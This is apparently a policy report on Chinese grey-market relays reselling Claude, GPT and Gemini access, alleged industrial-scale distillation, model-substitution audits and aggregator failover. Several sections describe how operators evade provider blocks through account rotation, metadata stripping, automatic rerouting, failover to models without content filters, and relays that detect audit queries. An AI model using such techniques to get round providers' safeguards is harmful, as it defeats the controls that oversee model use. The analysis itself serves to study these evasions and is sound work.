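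In September 2026 the National Security Agency, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA described a similar arrangement, alleging that Chinese AI companies had obtained billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok. According to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*, the agencies said the companies had sent their requests through the providers' own APIs, cloud platforms, aggregators and transfer stations. An operator with accounts on several of these services can keep serving customers when one service closes the operator's accounts.

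When a relay moves a conversation to another account, the new account has to send the earlier part again at full price, even if the provider had cached it for the first account. Qian lists this as one reason relay customers use more tokens than they expect. On Anthropic's API, switching accounts also uses up the pool's rate limits faster, because cached text does not count towards them.

If a throttle reduced the pool's capacity, the relay could raise its prices, cut its customers' quotas, or secretly switch some of them to a different model while it looked for more accounts.

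### Cheap access and the $59 package

Chinese developers describe how relays make money as "one fish, three meals", a phrase Qian uses to explain relay prices. A relay earns a markup on cheap access, increases its profit by substituting cheaper models or overstating token counts, and may sell records of what its customers typed.

The markup is the easiest of these to check. Relays commonly charge one yuan, or about 14 cents, for a dollar of use at official prices. At that rate, a heavily used subscription could plausibly pay for itself, as calculated earlier. Some offers are far cheaper. In an investigation for Vectoral, quoted by skybrian, Matt Lenhard found a package that offered $3,333 of Anthropic use for 425 yuan, or about $59, which is less than two cents on the dollar.

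The quoted rate of "roughly $0.13 of usage per $1 spent" cannot be right, because a buyer would then be paying more than seven times the official price. The figure is evidently the price in yuan of one dollar's worth of use, since 425 divided by 3,333 is 0.13. A dollar spent on this package buys about $56 of use at official prices.

| | Common relay rate | Lenhard's example |
|---|---|---|
| Price per $1 of official use, in yuan | 1.00 | 0.13 |
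| Price per $1 of official use, in dollars | $0.14 | $0.018 |
| Official use needed to recover a $200 subscription | $1,400 | About $11,300 |
| Income from $5 of free credit | $0.70 | $0.09 |

Shared subscriptions can hardly explain the lower price. At the $30 an hour assumed earlier for intensive coding, $11,300 of use would take 377 hours, more than half the hours in a month, and the plan's weekly limits would probably stop it long before. Farmed $5 credits are no better an explanation, because each would resell for nine cents and a phone verification alone costs 29 cents. Stolen cards or a large start-up credit could support the price, since a $100,000 credit would still bring in about $1,800.

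The package may also have been a lure. Lenhard found it on a price-comparison site run by a relay operator, in a market with affiliate programmes and a directory that holds a daily lottery for API keys. The listing does not prove that anyone received $3,333 of genuine Claude use. Customers who pay in advance also risk losing their balance if the relay disappears. Four of the 17 services that Zhang and colleagues identified had shut down by the time they finished their paper.

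### Swapped models and padded bills

In model substitution, a relay service sells access to one model but answers with a cheaper one. This works because the customer receives only text and a label. Qian gives the example of a customer who selects Claude Opus and gets an answer from a smaller Claude model, or from a Chinese model such as GLM or Qwen. Customers tend to notice only on difficult tasks, when the answers seem "dumbed-down", as Chinese users put it, and even then they have no simple way to prove the substitution.

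A relay could save money by secretly serving a cheaper model than the one it sells. In December 2025, Zhang and colleagues recorded official prices of $10 per million output tokens for GPT-5 and 42 cents for DeepSeek's chat model. A relay charging 14% of the official price would collect $1.40 per million output tokens sold as GPT-5, and would keep 98 cents of it if it used DeepSeek's model instead. It would lose money on input, collecting 17.5 cents per million tokens and paying DeepSeek 28. The swap is therefore profitable only while customers send less than about nine times as many tokens as they receive, unless the relay finds an even cheaper model or pays less for cached input.

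Even then, $59 would not easily cover the cost of the package. If tokens cost roughly $5 per million, the figure used earlier for Claude's coding tool, the package contains 667 million tokens. The buyer therefore pays about nine cents per million, less than a third of DeepSeek's price for input. An operator who delivered all of those tokens would need very cheap or stolen access, a small model of its own, or another source of income.

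A relay can save money without changing the model, for instance by reducing how long the model reasons before answering or by dropping the earlier part of a long conversation. It can also overstate token use. Qian points out that outsiders can't easily tell deliberate padding from the extra tokens that account rotation causes.

### The unverified trade in logs

Every prompt and answer passes through the relay's server, so the operator can log its customers' work. Logs from coding tools are especially useful for training other models, because they contain real engineering problems, the steps the model took, and signs of whether the programmer accepted the result. According to Qian, several Chinese developers have said publicly that the cheap tokens merely attract customers and that the real profit comes from the logs.

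Qian could not verify that operators collect and sell logs systematically, or find out who buys them. The most concrete evidence is several datasets of Claude Opus 4.6's reasoning on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data. The datasets' publishers do not make clear where the answers came from. They might have come from relays, but a researcher with an ordinary account could also have produced them. Qian also gives no price for logs, which readers would need to estimate how large a discount log sales could support. Log sales would explain prices below the cost of access, but so would stolen cards and substituted models.

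If a trade in logs of Claude's answers exists, it makes one kind of distillation hard for the provider to detect. A laboratory that buys the logs sends no requests of its own, and the logged traffic came from people doing ordinary work.

### The CISPA audit

Zhang and colleagues, most of them at the CISPA Helmholtz Center for Information Security in Germany, ran the most detailed test of whether relays deliver the model they advertise. They started with papers accepted by two AI conferences in 2024. Of 92 projects whose public code called a commercial model, 21 sent requests to a relay. The researchers searched the code-sharing site GitHub for those relays' addresses, found more relays in the projects that turned up, and repeated the search until no new ones appeared. They ended with 17 services used in 187 papers, 116 of which had passed peer review.

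Individuals with no verifiable identity ran 15 of the 17 services. The researchers bought access from only three, chosen for popularity and range of models, although Qian's summary says they audited all 17. They tested eight models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek at each of the three, for a total of 24 endpoints (an endpoint is one model sold by one service). They sent the same questions to the official APIs for comparison.

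The largest gap, 47.21 percentage points, was on a set of American medical licensing questions. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 83.82 per cent of them correctly through the official API and about 37 per cent through each of the relays. On a mathematics competition, one relay's version of Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 40 points below the official one. Other endpoints came close to the official results, and GPT-5-mini at one relay scored slightly higher than the official version on a set of graduate-level science questions.

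A low score alone does not show that the relay used another model. Gemini 2.5 Flash passed the identity test at all three services, and the researchers suspect the relays served the real model with its reasoning turned off or reduced. The three services agreed with the official answers on almost the same share of medical questions, between 49.57 and 49.65 per cent. Three operators who each degraded the model in their own way would probably not get such similar results. A shared supplier or a common default setting seems more likely, though the audit could not establish the cause.

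### How fingerprinting identifies a model

To identify the model behind an endpoint, the researchers used fingerprinting, which compares a model's answers with those of known models. Their program, LLMmap, sends a fixed set of questions chosen because models answer them differently. It represents the answers as a point, measures the distance from that point to reference points for about 60 models, and picks the nearest model as the match. For example, answers from the official GPT-5 API were at a distance of 13.14 from the GPT-5 reference, and answers from a relay that passed the check were at 16.24.

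Eleven of the 24 endpoints matched a model other than the one advertised. Another three matched the advertised model, but their distance from it was over 25 per cent greater than the official API's. The researchers also tested the program on six of their own servers, three that ran the advertised model and three that substituted another. It wrongly flagged the first group in 3 per cent of trials and missed substitution in 5 per cent. At that false alarm rate, 24 endpoints running the advertised models would produce fewer than one failure on average, so chance does not explain the eleven mismatches.

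The failures were of very different kinds.

| Nearest match | Endpoints | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A small open model from another company | 4 | GPT-4o-mini matched Qwen2.5-7B |
| A larger or newer model from the same company | 4 | GPT-5-mini matched GPT-5 |
| An older or non-reasoning model from the same company | 3 | DeepSeek-Reasoner matched DeepSeek-Chat |

A relay has little reason to replace GPT-5-mini with GPT-5, whose official price is five times as high. The researchers say one service that apparently substituted Gemini 2.5 Flash for Gemini 2.0 Flash was selling a cheaper model at a premium, but 2.5 Flash is the more expensive model in their own price list. Such mismatches could come from careless routing, a shortage of the right accounts, or a fingerprinting method that confuses closely related models. Receiving a different model from the one advertised matters a great deal for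 a scientific paper, but less for counting the use of OpenAI's or Google's models, because the request still went to the same company.

Two of the four matches with small open models are also doubtful. At two relays, the model sold as GPT-5 was matched most closely to GLM-4-9B, a Chinese model small enough to run on a single graphics card. Yet these endpoints scored only 2 to 8 points below the official GPT-5 in the mathematics competition, and the researchers acknowledge that such a small model should have done far worse. LLMmap returns the nearest model on its list even when the true model isn't on it. One of the two endpoints was 23.50 from its match, the greatest distance in the audit. It may have been running a strong model that the researchers had no reference for, or GPT-5 itself with altered settings.

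The match between GPT-4o-mini and Qwen2.5-7B is more believable. When the researchers tested Qwen directly, it scored within two points of the official GPT-4o-mini on the science questions, but only 3 per cent in the mathematics competition, compared with 14 per cent for GPT-4o-mini. A customer who asked easier questions might never have noticed the swap.

A second method compared the spread of answers from relay and official endpoints without trying to identify the model. The difference was statistically significant in 40 of 66 comparisons. This suggests that relays often behave differently from the official service, but altered settings could cause such a difference as easily as another model could.

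### Why 46 per cent of resold traffic is not fake

The audit's headline figure is a share of endpoints, and it includes DeepSeek models, which people in China can buy without a relay. DeepSeek accounted for six of the 24 endpoints and four of the eleven failures. Of the 18 endpoints sold as OpenAI or Google models, seven failed, but only three of those matched another company's model. On this evidence, about 17 per cent of the American endpoints sent requests to another company's model, though two of the three matches are the doubtful GPT-5 ones.

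Endpoints also differ in how much traffic they carry. If most customers of a relay use one genuine model, a fake version of another model affects few requests. The researchers did not measure traffic, and they limit their conclusions about model identity to the endpoints they tested between September and December 2025.

Relays that sell Claude at a tenth of the official price could be considerably worse than those in the audit, which included no Claude models and mostly covered endpoints costing between 0.6 and 1.1 times the official price. Within that sample, price did not predict how far a model's accuracy fell. A high price is therefore not a good reason to trust a relay, but the result is weak evidence about relays that charge much less than any in the audit.

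### GateScope and BazaarLink

*Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways* (Lin, Wan and colleagues, 2026) fills part of this gap because it presents GateScope, a testing program that covers Claude. GateScope prompts models to solve problems step by step in a fixed format, then records features such as whether the answer is correct and the number and length of the steps. For each of 24 models, a separate classifier uses these features to predict whether a response came from that model. Lin and colleagues used GateScope to test ten commercial gateways, which they did not name.

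GateScope measures the share of answers that match the advertised model, so it can detect a service that substitutes another model only some of the time. For GPT-5, the share ranged from 13 to 97 per cent across nine gateways, compared with 97 per cent for OpenAI's own API. Five of the nine scored 89 per cent or more. The six gateways that sold Claude Sonnet 4 ranged from 58 to 97 per cent and averaged 77 per cent, compared with 97 per cent for Anthropic's API. If genuine answers matched as often through a gateway as they did directly, about a fifth of the gateways' Claude answers came from another model. The true share of substituted answers could be lower, because a gateway that shortens prompts or changes settings can make the real model's answers less likely to match.

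Lin and colleagues also held 25-turn conversations in which they told the model a fact early and asked for it again at the end. Claude Sonnet 4 returned the fact correctly in all five official trials but in none of the five trials at one gateway. That gateway may have used a weaker model or dropped the start of the conversation to save tokens.

For GPT-4o, eight of the ten gateways charged what their published prices and reported token counts implied, while the other two overcharged by 7.6 and 62.8 per cent. This comparison would not reveal padded token counts because it uses the gateways' own figures. One gateway reported about 80 per cent more output tokens than OpenAI's API did for the same conversation, which could mean padding or longer answers. Seven gateways gave no discount for cached input, although almost half the input came from the cache when the conversation ran through OpenAI's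 API.

Some of these gateways may be authorised aggregators, which resell access with the providers' agreement. Six of the ten charged about the same as OpenAI for the test conversation, whereas discount relays attract customers by charging less. The results therefore cover a mixed group of intermediaries, which may not include the cheapest relays.

The lowest estimate comes from BazaarLink's *Model Substitution in the Black-Box LLM API Resale Market* (2026). Over two weeks in April 2026, the company ran 625 tests on 171 endpoints and found signs of substitution at ten, or 6 per cent. Only two of the 149 endpoints with enough tests showed such signs repeatedly. BazaarLink is a vendor with a commercial interest in how customers see this market, and it does not name the endpoints.

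BazaarLink's method also tends to undercount substitution. It combined several kinds of evidence before classifying an endpoint, while Zhang and colleagues counted any mismatch with the advertised version. It averaged fewer than four tests per endpoint, so it could miss a relay that substitutes models only occasionally. A relay might also recognise test questions and send them to the real model, and BazaarLink concedes that endpoints may treat test traffic differently. Relays have a growing incentive to do this, since Zhang and colleagues report that some now advertise "model verification passed" badges.

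| Audit | Sample | Main result | Effect on an estimate of substitution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | 24 endpoints at 3 relays | 46% failed the fingerprint test | Too high for counting, since most failures stayed with the same company |
| Lin and colleagues | 10 unnamed gateways | 58–97% of Claude Sonnet 4 answers matched | Altered settings can look like substitution |
| BazaarLink | 171 unnamed endpoints | 6% flagged once, 1% repeatedly | Few tests and a strict rule favour a low figure |

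### Counting what reaches the provider

Some traffic that relays sell as a restricted model never reaches that model. Taken at face value, the audits suggest that about 79 to 99 per cent does reach it. The lower figure comes from the Claude answers in GateScope and the higher one from BazaarLink's repeated signals. Neither audit weighted its results by traffic or focused on the cheapest relays, so the range can be used as a starting point for a calculation but not as an estimate of the whole market.

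Padded bills widen the gap between the Claude tokens a relay sells and the tokens it uses. Suppose a relay bills its customers for 100 million Claude tokens, but overstates every count by a tenth and answers a fifth of the requests with other models. Anthropic would process only about 73 million tokens, so an estimate of the relay's Claude use based on its sales would be more than a third too high.

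Revenue is an even less reliable guide because prices vary. A relay with $1 million in sales would have sold about $7 million of use at official prices if it charged the common rate, but $56 million at the rate in Lenhard's example. The provider's records avoid this problem because they contain only requests that arrived, but they do not show which requests came through a relay unless the provider has already identified the accounts in the pool.

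The same difficulty would arise during an emergency throttle. If a relay kept selling "Claude" at its usual volume after Anthropic had cut every account's limit, it might have found more accounts or switched its customers to an open Chinese model. Only the extra accounts would count as leakage from Anthropic's throttle. Investigators would need fingerprints of the relay's answers from before and during the cut to tell which had happened.

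## Switching between AI providers and cloud platforms

A customer who reaches a usage limit can often lawfully buy the same model from another seller, or a similar model from a competitor, instead of using a relay service. Software can make the switch in seconds. In an emergency throttle, switching could matter more than the grey market because every ordinary business customer can do it.

### One model, several sellers

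Anthropic sells Claude through its own API, and Amazon and Google sell it through their clouds. Authorised aggregators offer many providers' models through one interface. OpenRouter (2026) calls itself the first and largest of these marketplaces. It lists Claude Opus 5 as available from Anthropic, Google and Amazon Bedrock, Amazon's service for AI models. A customer can use all three with one account and one balance of prepaid credit. Sacra's *OpenRouter growing 29% MoM at $140M/year* (2026) puts the aggregator's fee at about 5 per cent.

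Vantage's *OpenRouter Provider Economics* (2026) estimates that on 26 August OpenRouter sent 259 billion tokens to Claude Platform on AWS and 252 billion to Amazon Bedrock, at a combined cost of about $3.2 million. Bedrock also sells other companies' models, so not all of its tokens went to Claude. Still, a throttle that covered only accounts held directly with Anthropic could have missed most of this use.

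Each channel seems to count use separately. When one host of a model rejects a request because of a rate limit, OpenRouter sends it to the model's next host, which would be pointless if the hosts shared one count. Brucato likewise assumed a separate quota in each of four Amazon regions when estimating the cost of stolen cloud access.

Counting each seller's usage separately weakens a throttle even when every seller takes part. Suppose a customer may use an amount *L* through each of three channels but normally uses only *L* in total, all of it from the maker. If all three sellers halve their limits, the customer can still use 1.5 *L* and loses nothing. The cut affects this customer only when each limit falls below a third of *L*. To halve the customer's use, the sellers would have to add up its use across all three channels or cut each limit to a sixth of *L*. Withdrawing a model, as Anthropic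 did in June, avoids the problem because no channel has any allowance left.

### Automatic failover, step by step

Failover means automatically resending a failed request to another host or model. Suppose a company's program requests Claude Sonnet 4.6 through OpenRouter. OpenRouter moves any host with a significant outage in the last 30 seconds to the back of the queue. It picks one of the others to try first, with probability proportional to the inverse square of its price. Among these, a host that charges $1 per million tokens is nine times as likely to be picked as one that charges $3.

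If the chosen host has no allowance left, it returns error code 429 ("Too Many Requests"). OpenRouter then sends the request to the next host by default, so the company's programmers need not have planned for it. If every host rejects the request, OpenRouter can try other models, but only those the customer has listed in advance. It tries them in order and returns the last error if they all fail. The customer pays the price of the model that answered and normally nothing for the failed attempts.

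Besides rate limits, OpenRouter's *Model Fallbacks* lists downtime, prompts that are too long for the model, and refusals by a content filter as triggers for switching to another model. If a provider blocked certain kinds of request in an emergency, OpenRouter might therefore send some of them to a model without a filter.

Customers can also run failover themselves. LiteLLM's *Fallbacks (Provider Failover)* describes a program that retries a failed call a set number of times and then switches to another model or provider. An aggregator could turn off failover for a throttled model on its own servers, but not in software that runs on a customer's computers. Nous Research's *Fallback Providers* describes an AI agent, a program that carries out long tasks by itself, that uses another provider after a refusal. If the refusal includes the time when the limit will reset, the agent returns to the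 first provider at exactly that time. Otherwise, it waits for a minute at first and for up to four hours after repeated failures. If a provider put the end time of a throttle in its error messages, many agents could return at that moment.

This kind of failover responds to errors, and OpenRouter warns that a bad answer without an error code will not trigger it. A provider that slowed its answers instead of refusing requests would probably cause fewer switches, although OpenRouter also sends less traffic to slow hosts.

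### How much OpenRouter handles

OpenRouter processed 5.4 trillion tokens in the week of 1 December 2025 and 250 trillion in the last full week of November 2026, according to its *State of AI, 2026* (2026). Over the year, the number of companies running models for its customers grew from 78 to 131.

Much of the growth in tokens came from agents, which resend the same files and instructions to the model at every step. In October the average agent request contained 86,200 tokens, compared with about 3,500 for a request from a key that OpenRouter classified as human. Agents accounted for 79 per cent of tokens in November, up from 19 per cent a year earlier. Between early January and late November, paid tokens rose 52-fold, while spending on them rose 8.4-fold.

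These figures leave out the model makers' own APIs, cloud platforms and consumer apps, as Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026) points out, so they do not give OpenRouter's share of the market. OpenRouter's customers have also chosen a service built for switching, so they can probably change models more easily than a company whose software works with only one model.

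### What the model's maker can see

A direct customer gives the AI model's maker an account name, payment details and an IP address. A customer of an aggregator gives these to the aggregator, and the maker sees traffic from the aggregator's account. Even the aggregator may know little about the customer. OpenRouter, for example, lets people sign up with a Google or GitHub account or a cryptocurrency wallet.

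OpenRouter's *User Tracking* explains that when a provider requires a user identifier, OpenRouter sends a hash, a string computed from the customer's identifier, and never the identifier itself. Developers whose apps run on OpenRouter can also supply an identifier for each of their users, which OpenRouter uses in computing the hash. If a developer supplies none, all the app's users look like one user to the provider, and a block aimed at one of them can cut off the rest. OpenAI's *How to Incorporate a Safety Identifier* similarly recommends that developers hash a username or email address, or send a session ID for visitors who have not logged in.

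Other intermediaries hide their users completely. The search company DuckDuckGo runs a chat service, Duck.ai, that removes IP addresses and other personal metadata before forwarding prompts, so its requests to OpenAI and Anthropic appear to come from DuckDuckGo itself. DuckDuckGo has agreements with all of its model providers, so they have accepted that they cannot tell one user from another.

| Route | Whom the maker can tell apart |
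|---|---|
| Direct account | Each account holder |
| OpenRouter, where the developer identifies its users | Each user, as a hash, if the maker requires one |
| OpenRouter, where the developer does not | The developer's account as a whole |
| Duck.ai | DuckDuckGo as a whole |

With a hashed user identifier, a maker could limit or suspend one user without learning who they are. But a person who also has a direct account with the maker, or a second account with the aggregator, will usually appear as two unrelated users. The maker could limit Duck.ai only as a whole, and DuckDuckGo would be responsible for dividing the remaining allowance among its users, voluntarily or because a rule required it.

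Tracing customers who switched hosts during a throttle depends on what records the new host kept. OpenRouter sorts hosts by their data policies. Some routinely store nothing after answering a prompt, while others may keep prompts and answers solely to prevent abuse. A host that routinely stores nothing would have few records to search.

### Failover in the September advisory

In their September advisory on distillation, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), the NSA, CISA and FBI describe much the same methods. They allege that six Chinese companies spread their requests so that no single provider could detect the campaign, and switched automatically to another pathway when a provider tried to block them. Manufacturing Business Technology's *CISA Releases Advisory on China-Based Attacks Targeting AI Companies* adds that the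 alleged system routed requests centrally, removed identifying metadata automatically and managed quotas to keep costs down. Johnson (2026) reports in *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* that the requests also went to different models. A Chinese embassy spokesman called the allegations a deliberate attack on China's AI development, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, and none of the six companies responded to requests for comment.

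If the agencies are right, a block by one provider mostly moved the traffic elsewhere. They recommend that model providers, clouds and aggregators compare what they see, because each sees only part of the activity. This would be difficult because many legitimate customers show the same individual signs. For example, the agencies describe aggregators that "automatically obfuscate user metadata", but OpenRouter and DuckDuckGo do this to protect privacy. OpenRouter also switches to another provider by default when one fails.

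The agencies also advise providers to alter their answers subtly when they suspect distillation. Software that reacts only to error codes would not detect the change, but the agencies say the Chinese companies already test the quality of answers to detect such countermeasures. The Next Web objects that customers wrongly suspected of distillation would get worse answers without knowing it.

### What customers lose by changing models

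Customers should get the same quality if they buy the same model from another seller, but may not if they change models. The best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are some months behind the leading closed ones. Amazon released an open-weight model called Ergo on 1 December 2026. Ergo passed 65 per cent of the tasks in Amazon's own coding test, while Claude Opus 5.5 passed 85 per cent but cost ten times as much, according to The Rundown AI's *Amazon's Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (December 2026). The Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro did better than Ergo on two coding tests.

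Many customers would tolerate that difference. Suppose a company gives Opus 100 coding tasks a day, of which it completes 85, and a throttle halves the company's allowance. Opus would then complete about 42. If the company sent the other 50 tasks to Ergo, and Ergo did as well on them as on Amazon's test, the two together would complete about 75. The throttle would have halved the company's use of Opus, as intended if Opus was behaving dangerously. But it would have failed if the aim was to reduce AI use in general, because the company would still be sending as many tasks as before.

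Open-weight models handled 78 per cent of OpenRouter's tokens in late November, but closed models accounted for nearly three quarters of the spending, so customers paid roughly ten times as much per token for closed models. People who pay that much presumably have work for which the cheaper models are not good enough, and some of them would wait for a short throttle to end.

### Whether other providers have room

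Hosts of open-weight models can expand quickly. OpenRouter's figures imply that these models handled about 133 trillion tokens in the week of 9 November and 195 trillion two weeks later. The increase of 62 trillion exceeded all closed-model use on the platform in the later week, which was about 55 trillion.

However, the most heavily used open-weight models are small and cheap, and customers leaving Opus would want something stronger. OpenRouter's *LLM Rankings* show 9.8 trillion tokens for Claude Opus 5.5 in the week to 7 December. Moving half of that traffic to the most popular DeepSeek model would increase that model's traffic by only 6 per cent, but moving it to Kimi K3.1 Pro would almost double Kimi's. Anthropic's direct customers would add further traffic, and OpenRouter's data do not show how many there are.

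A competitor's limits would also slow the move. OpenAI recommends that its larger customers increase their usage by at most 50% every fifteen minutes. At that pace, a tenfold increase takes an hour and a half. That would delay large customers in a throttle lasting a few hours but make little difference in one lasting a week.

### Running a downloaded model

A customer could avoid providers altogether by running an open-weight model, but the strong ones need expensive hardware. Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra, one of the ten most used models on OpenRouter, has 550 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. At one byte each, they fill 550 gigabytes, which takes seven data-centre graphics cards with 80 gigabytes of memory each, plus at least one more to leave room for the users' text.

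If each card rents for $2 an hour, eight cards cost $384 a day. Agent users on OpenRouter paid an average of 12 cents per million tokens in early November, so the same money would buy 3.2 billion tokens, or about 37,000 average agent requests. Few individuals or small firms need that many requests in a day, and most would do better to buy tokens from a company that already runs open-weight models. A government could ask those companies to join a throttle, but the House bill would not cover the smaller ones. A provider's throttle also could not reach a company that already had the model and the hardware to run it.

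## How large the resale market is

Relay services publish nothing comparable to OpenRouter's weekly token counts, so estimates of their size rely on indirect evidence. Anthropic counts requests from accounts it has caught, security researchers count servers, and journalists count firms. Converting any of these counts into tokens requires assumptions that can change the estimate a hundredfold.

### Anthropic's counts of laboratory traffic

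Of the 16 million exchanges in its February 2026 disclosure, Anthropic attributed over 13 million to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. MiniMax therefore accounted for nearly four fifths of the alleged traffic. Anthropic did not say how long the campaigns lasted, so the total does not give a daily rate.

Anthropic also did not say whether the 24,000 fraudulent accounts in that disclosure included the more than 20,000 run by one proxy network. If they did, one reseller supplied most of the accounts. Anthropic presented the 16 million figure as the laboratories' own use, so it presumably excludes requests that this network carried for unrelated customers.

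AsiaOne's *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* (2026) reports that in June, in a letter seen by Reuters, Anthropic accused Alibaba of the largest known attack of this kind on Anthropic. Lawfare's *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* reports 28.8 million exchanges through more than 25,000 accounts between 22 April and 5 June, or about 640,000 a day.

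Three months later, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) accused seven laboratories and gave exchange counts for five of them, each covering a different period.

| Laboratory | Exchanges alleged (more than) | Period in 2026 | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | 151 million | May to July | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | 23 million | May to July | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 12.1 million | 14 days in July | 860,000 |
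| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | 20,000 |

The five counts add up to about 190 million exchanges, more than eleven times the February total. The sum is probably too low even for these five companies, because DeepSeek's count covers only two weeks. The sum excludes the 28.8 million in the June letter because the September count for Alibaba covers most of that period.

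The increase between the two Alibaba figures may reflect growth in traffic, later detection of older traffic, or both. If both figures are complete, at most 28.8 million of the 151 million exchanges took place before 6 June. The other 122 million took place in the next eight weeks, at about 2.2 million a day, more than three times the earlier rate. That rate is possible, because Anthropic reports a peak of nearly 3 million a day. But by September Anthropic may also have linked Alibaba to traffic from May that it had not recognised in June. Stripe's figures on abusive trials also don't separate growth from better detection.

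The number of accounts is a poor guide to the amount of use. At Alibaba's peak, Anthropic counted more than 3,500 accounts, each sending about 850 exchanges a day, while the average account in the February disclosure sent about 670 in total. Adding up the laboratories' accounts would also count some twice, because Anthropic found that some of Alibaba's accounts also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi.

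Outsiders cannot check these figures, because only Anthropic and its partners hold the network addresses, request metadata and similar evidence that Anthropic uses to attribute traffic to a laboratory. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in stopping competitors from copying Claude. But its servers recorded the requests, so it can count them better than anyone else.

### Customers who do not appear in the laboratory counts

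Anthropic gives no exchange counts for the other two laboratories, SenseTime and MiniMax. It says SenseTime bought transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude from data vendors. Qian could not establish who buys relay services' logs, but Anthropic names SenseTime as an alleged buyer. A laboratory that buys transcripts does not add to the count of distillation requests, even though other users' ordinary requests produced the data.

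Anthropic says MiniMax set up its own relay service through a shell company. The service sells only Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, and Anthropic infers that MiniMax created it to collect customers' exchanges with the models. If so, its traffic is part of both the retail market and a distillation campaign, and an estimate that added the two would count it twice.

Some people may have used Claude through resold accounts without knowing it. Anthropic alleges that Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 of its own customers' requests to Claude in ten days, through 5,380 accounts, and presented the answers as those of its Kimi model. Auditors found the reverse substitution at relays. Moonshot's requests would average between five and six per account per day. In an emergency throttle, Moonshot could send these customers back to Kimi, and they might not notice.

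A single commercial customer can use Claude as much as an AI lab does. Anthropic describes a Chinese app studio that ran more than 20 dating apps and used Claude, which it accessed through Chinese resellers, to write as 4,700 invented people. These invented people exchanged about 2.36 million messages with the apps' users in two weeks of April. That is nearly 170,000 a day, about eight times the daily rate Anthropic attributes to Xiaomi. In another case, one account was a relay for more than a dozen unrelated customers, who exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude in a few days.

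Anthropic found these customers because it was investigating fraud and biological research. A student who uses a relay to debug homework would not prompt such an investigation. The cases support Qian's view that the laboratories are only part of the market, but they don't show how large the rest is.

### The joint advisory and the replies to it

In their September advisory, the NSA, CISA and FBI accuse six companies: DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies put the total since at least late 2024 at "billions of tokens across millions of exchanges" and think the Chinese government probably knew. Anthropic's September list includes all of these companies except StepFun, as well as Xiaomi and SenseTime.

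The agencies' figure of "billions" of tokens is best read as a minimum. The average request from a human user on OpenRouter contains about 3,500 tokens. At that length, the 190 million exchanges Anthropic counted would total 665 billion tokens from Claude alone, in less than five months.

The advisory's dates are also inconsistent. It says DeepSeek distilled a list of models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models. The list includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, but OpenAI and Anthropic released those in August and September 2025, months after the early-2025 date the advisory gives for R1. The agencies may have merged several campaigns into one entry. The error makes the advisory a weak basis for estimating how fast the traffic grew, though it does not refute the allegation.

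The Chinese embassy rejected the advisory, and the six companies did not comment on it. The embassy had already called an earlier White House memo on distillation "pure slander" and said that China takes protecting intellectual property seriously, according to PC Gamer's *White House claim that China is 'engaged in deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns'*. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, had spoken of tens of thousands of proxy accounts. That matches Anthropic's figures, but PC Gamer suspects that Anthropic helped bring the matter to the White House, so both may come from the same source.

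Alibaba did not respond to the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, about the June accusation. Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*, quote Tian Feng, a former head of a SenseTime research institute, who attributes the accusation to "technological hegemony anxiety" and points out that distillation is common throughout the industry. Anthropic also calls distillation a legitimate technique, so the dispute is about using false accounts to distill a competitor's model. The embassy rejects the accusation outright and Tian questions its motive, but neither offers a different count.

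China's government treats the relay market as real. In June the Ministry of State Security warned developers that using grey-market relay services risked privacy breaches and illicit trading in data (Jiang, 2026, *China warns of security risks in relay services for foreign AI models*).

### Team Cymru's scan

The security company Team Cymru looked for the relays themselves in data from scanners, which contact addresses across the internet and recognise software by its replies. *80,000 relay servers help users in China* (Markovic, 2026) reports that the company confirmed 10,867 relays in eight days of data and later raised the number to more than 80,000. The 10,867 relays were spread over 457 networks. The largest hosting company had about 11 per cent of them, so persuading it to remove its relays would have eliminated about 1,200.

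In this count, a relay is any server that runs relay software, whether or not it is run as a business. The software is free for anyone to install. Cimpanu (2026) notes in *Network of 10,000 AI servers masks Chinese malicious activity* that companies typically use such gateways internally, to store answers to repeated queries and save tokens. A server that a programmer uses to share a subscription with two friends would also count, as would one that somebody set up and abandoned.

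Customer numbers suggest that most of the relays are small. The two resellers whose users Okta could see each had fewer than a thousand customers, 881 in one case. If all 80,000 relays had 881 customers each, the total would be about 70 million, which is implausible for a trade that mainly serves programmers. In one group of relays that Team Cymru examined more closely, a little over 4,000 IP addresses in China and Hong Kong connected to 304 relays, or about 13 per relay. An address may represent an office with many users or another relay.

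The scan probably also missed many relays. Of the first 10,867 it found, more than 99 per cent ran either sub2api (9,456) or its predecessor, Claude Relay Service (1,353). Matt Lenhard's investigation for Vectoral looked at relays with public shopfronts and found that almost all of them ran one of two other programs, one-api or new-api. An operator can run a shopfront on one server and the account pool behind it on another, so Team Cymru may have counted many private servers and account pools while missing many of the shops where customers pay.

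However, a commercial trade exists around sub2api. Its GitHub page lists 26 sponsors, of which 15 sell access to models through relays, 2 sell accounts, and 7 sell residential proxies, which route traffic through home internet connections. Since these businesses advertise there, the program's users are probably not all hobbyists.

In *Demystifying Real-world LLM Service Freeloading* (2026), Hou, Wang and colleagues found 513 public projects that turn the free use offered by AI websites and apps into an API, and 93 per cent of these projects dated from 2026. They traced 1,588 routes from the projects to 64 AI services. About a fifth of the routes could choose or rotate among several accounts.

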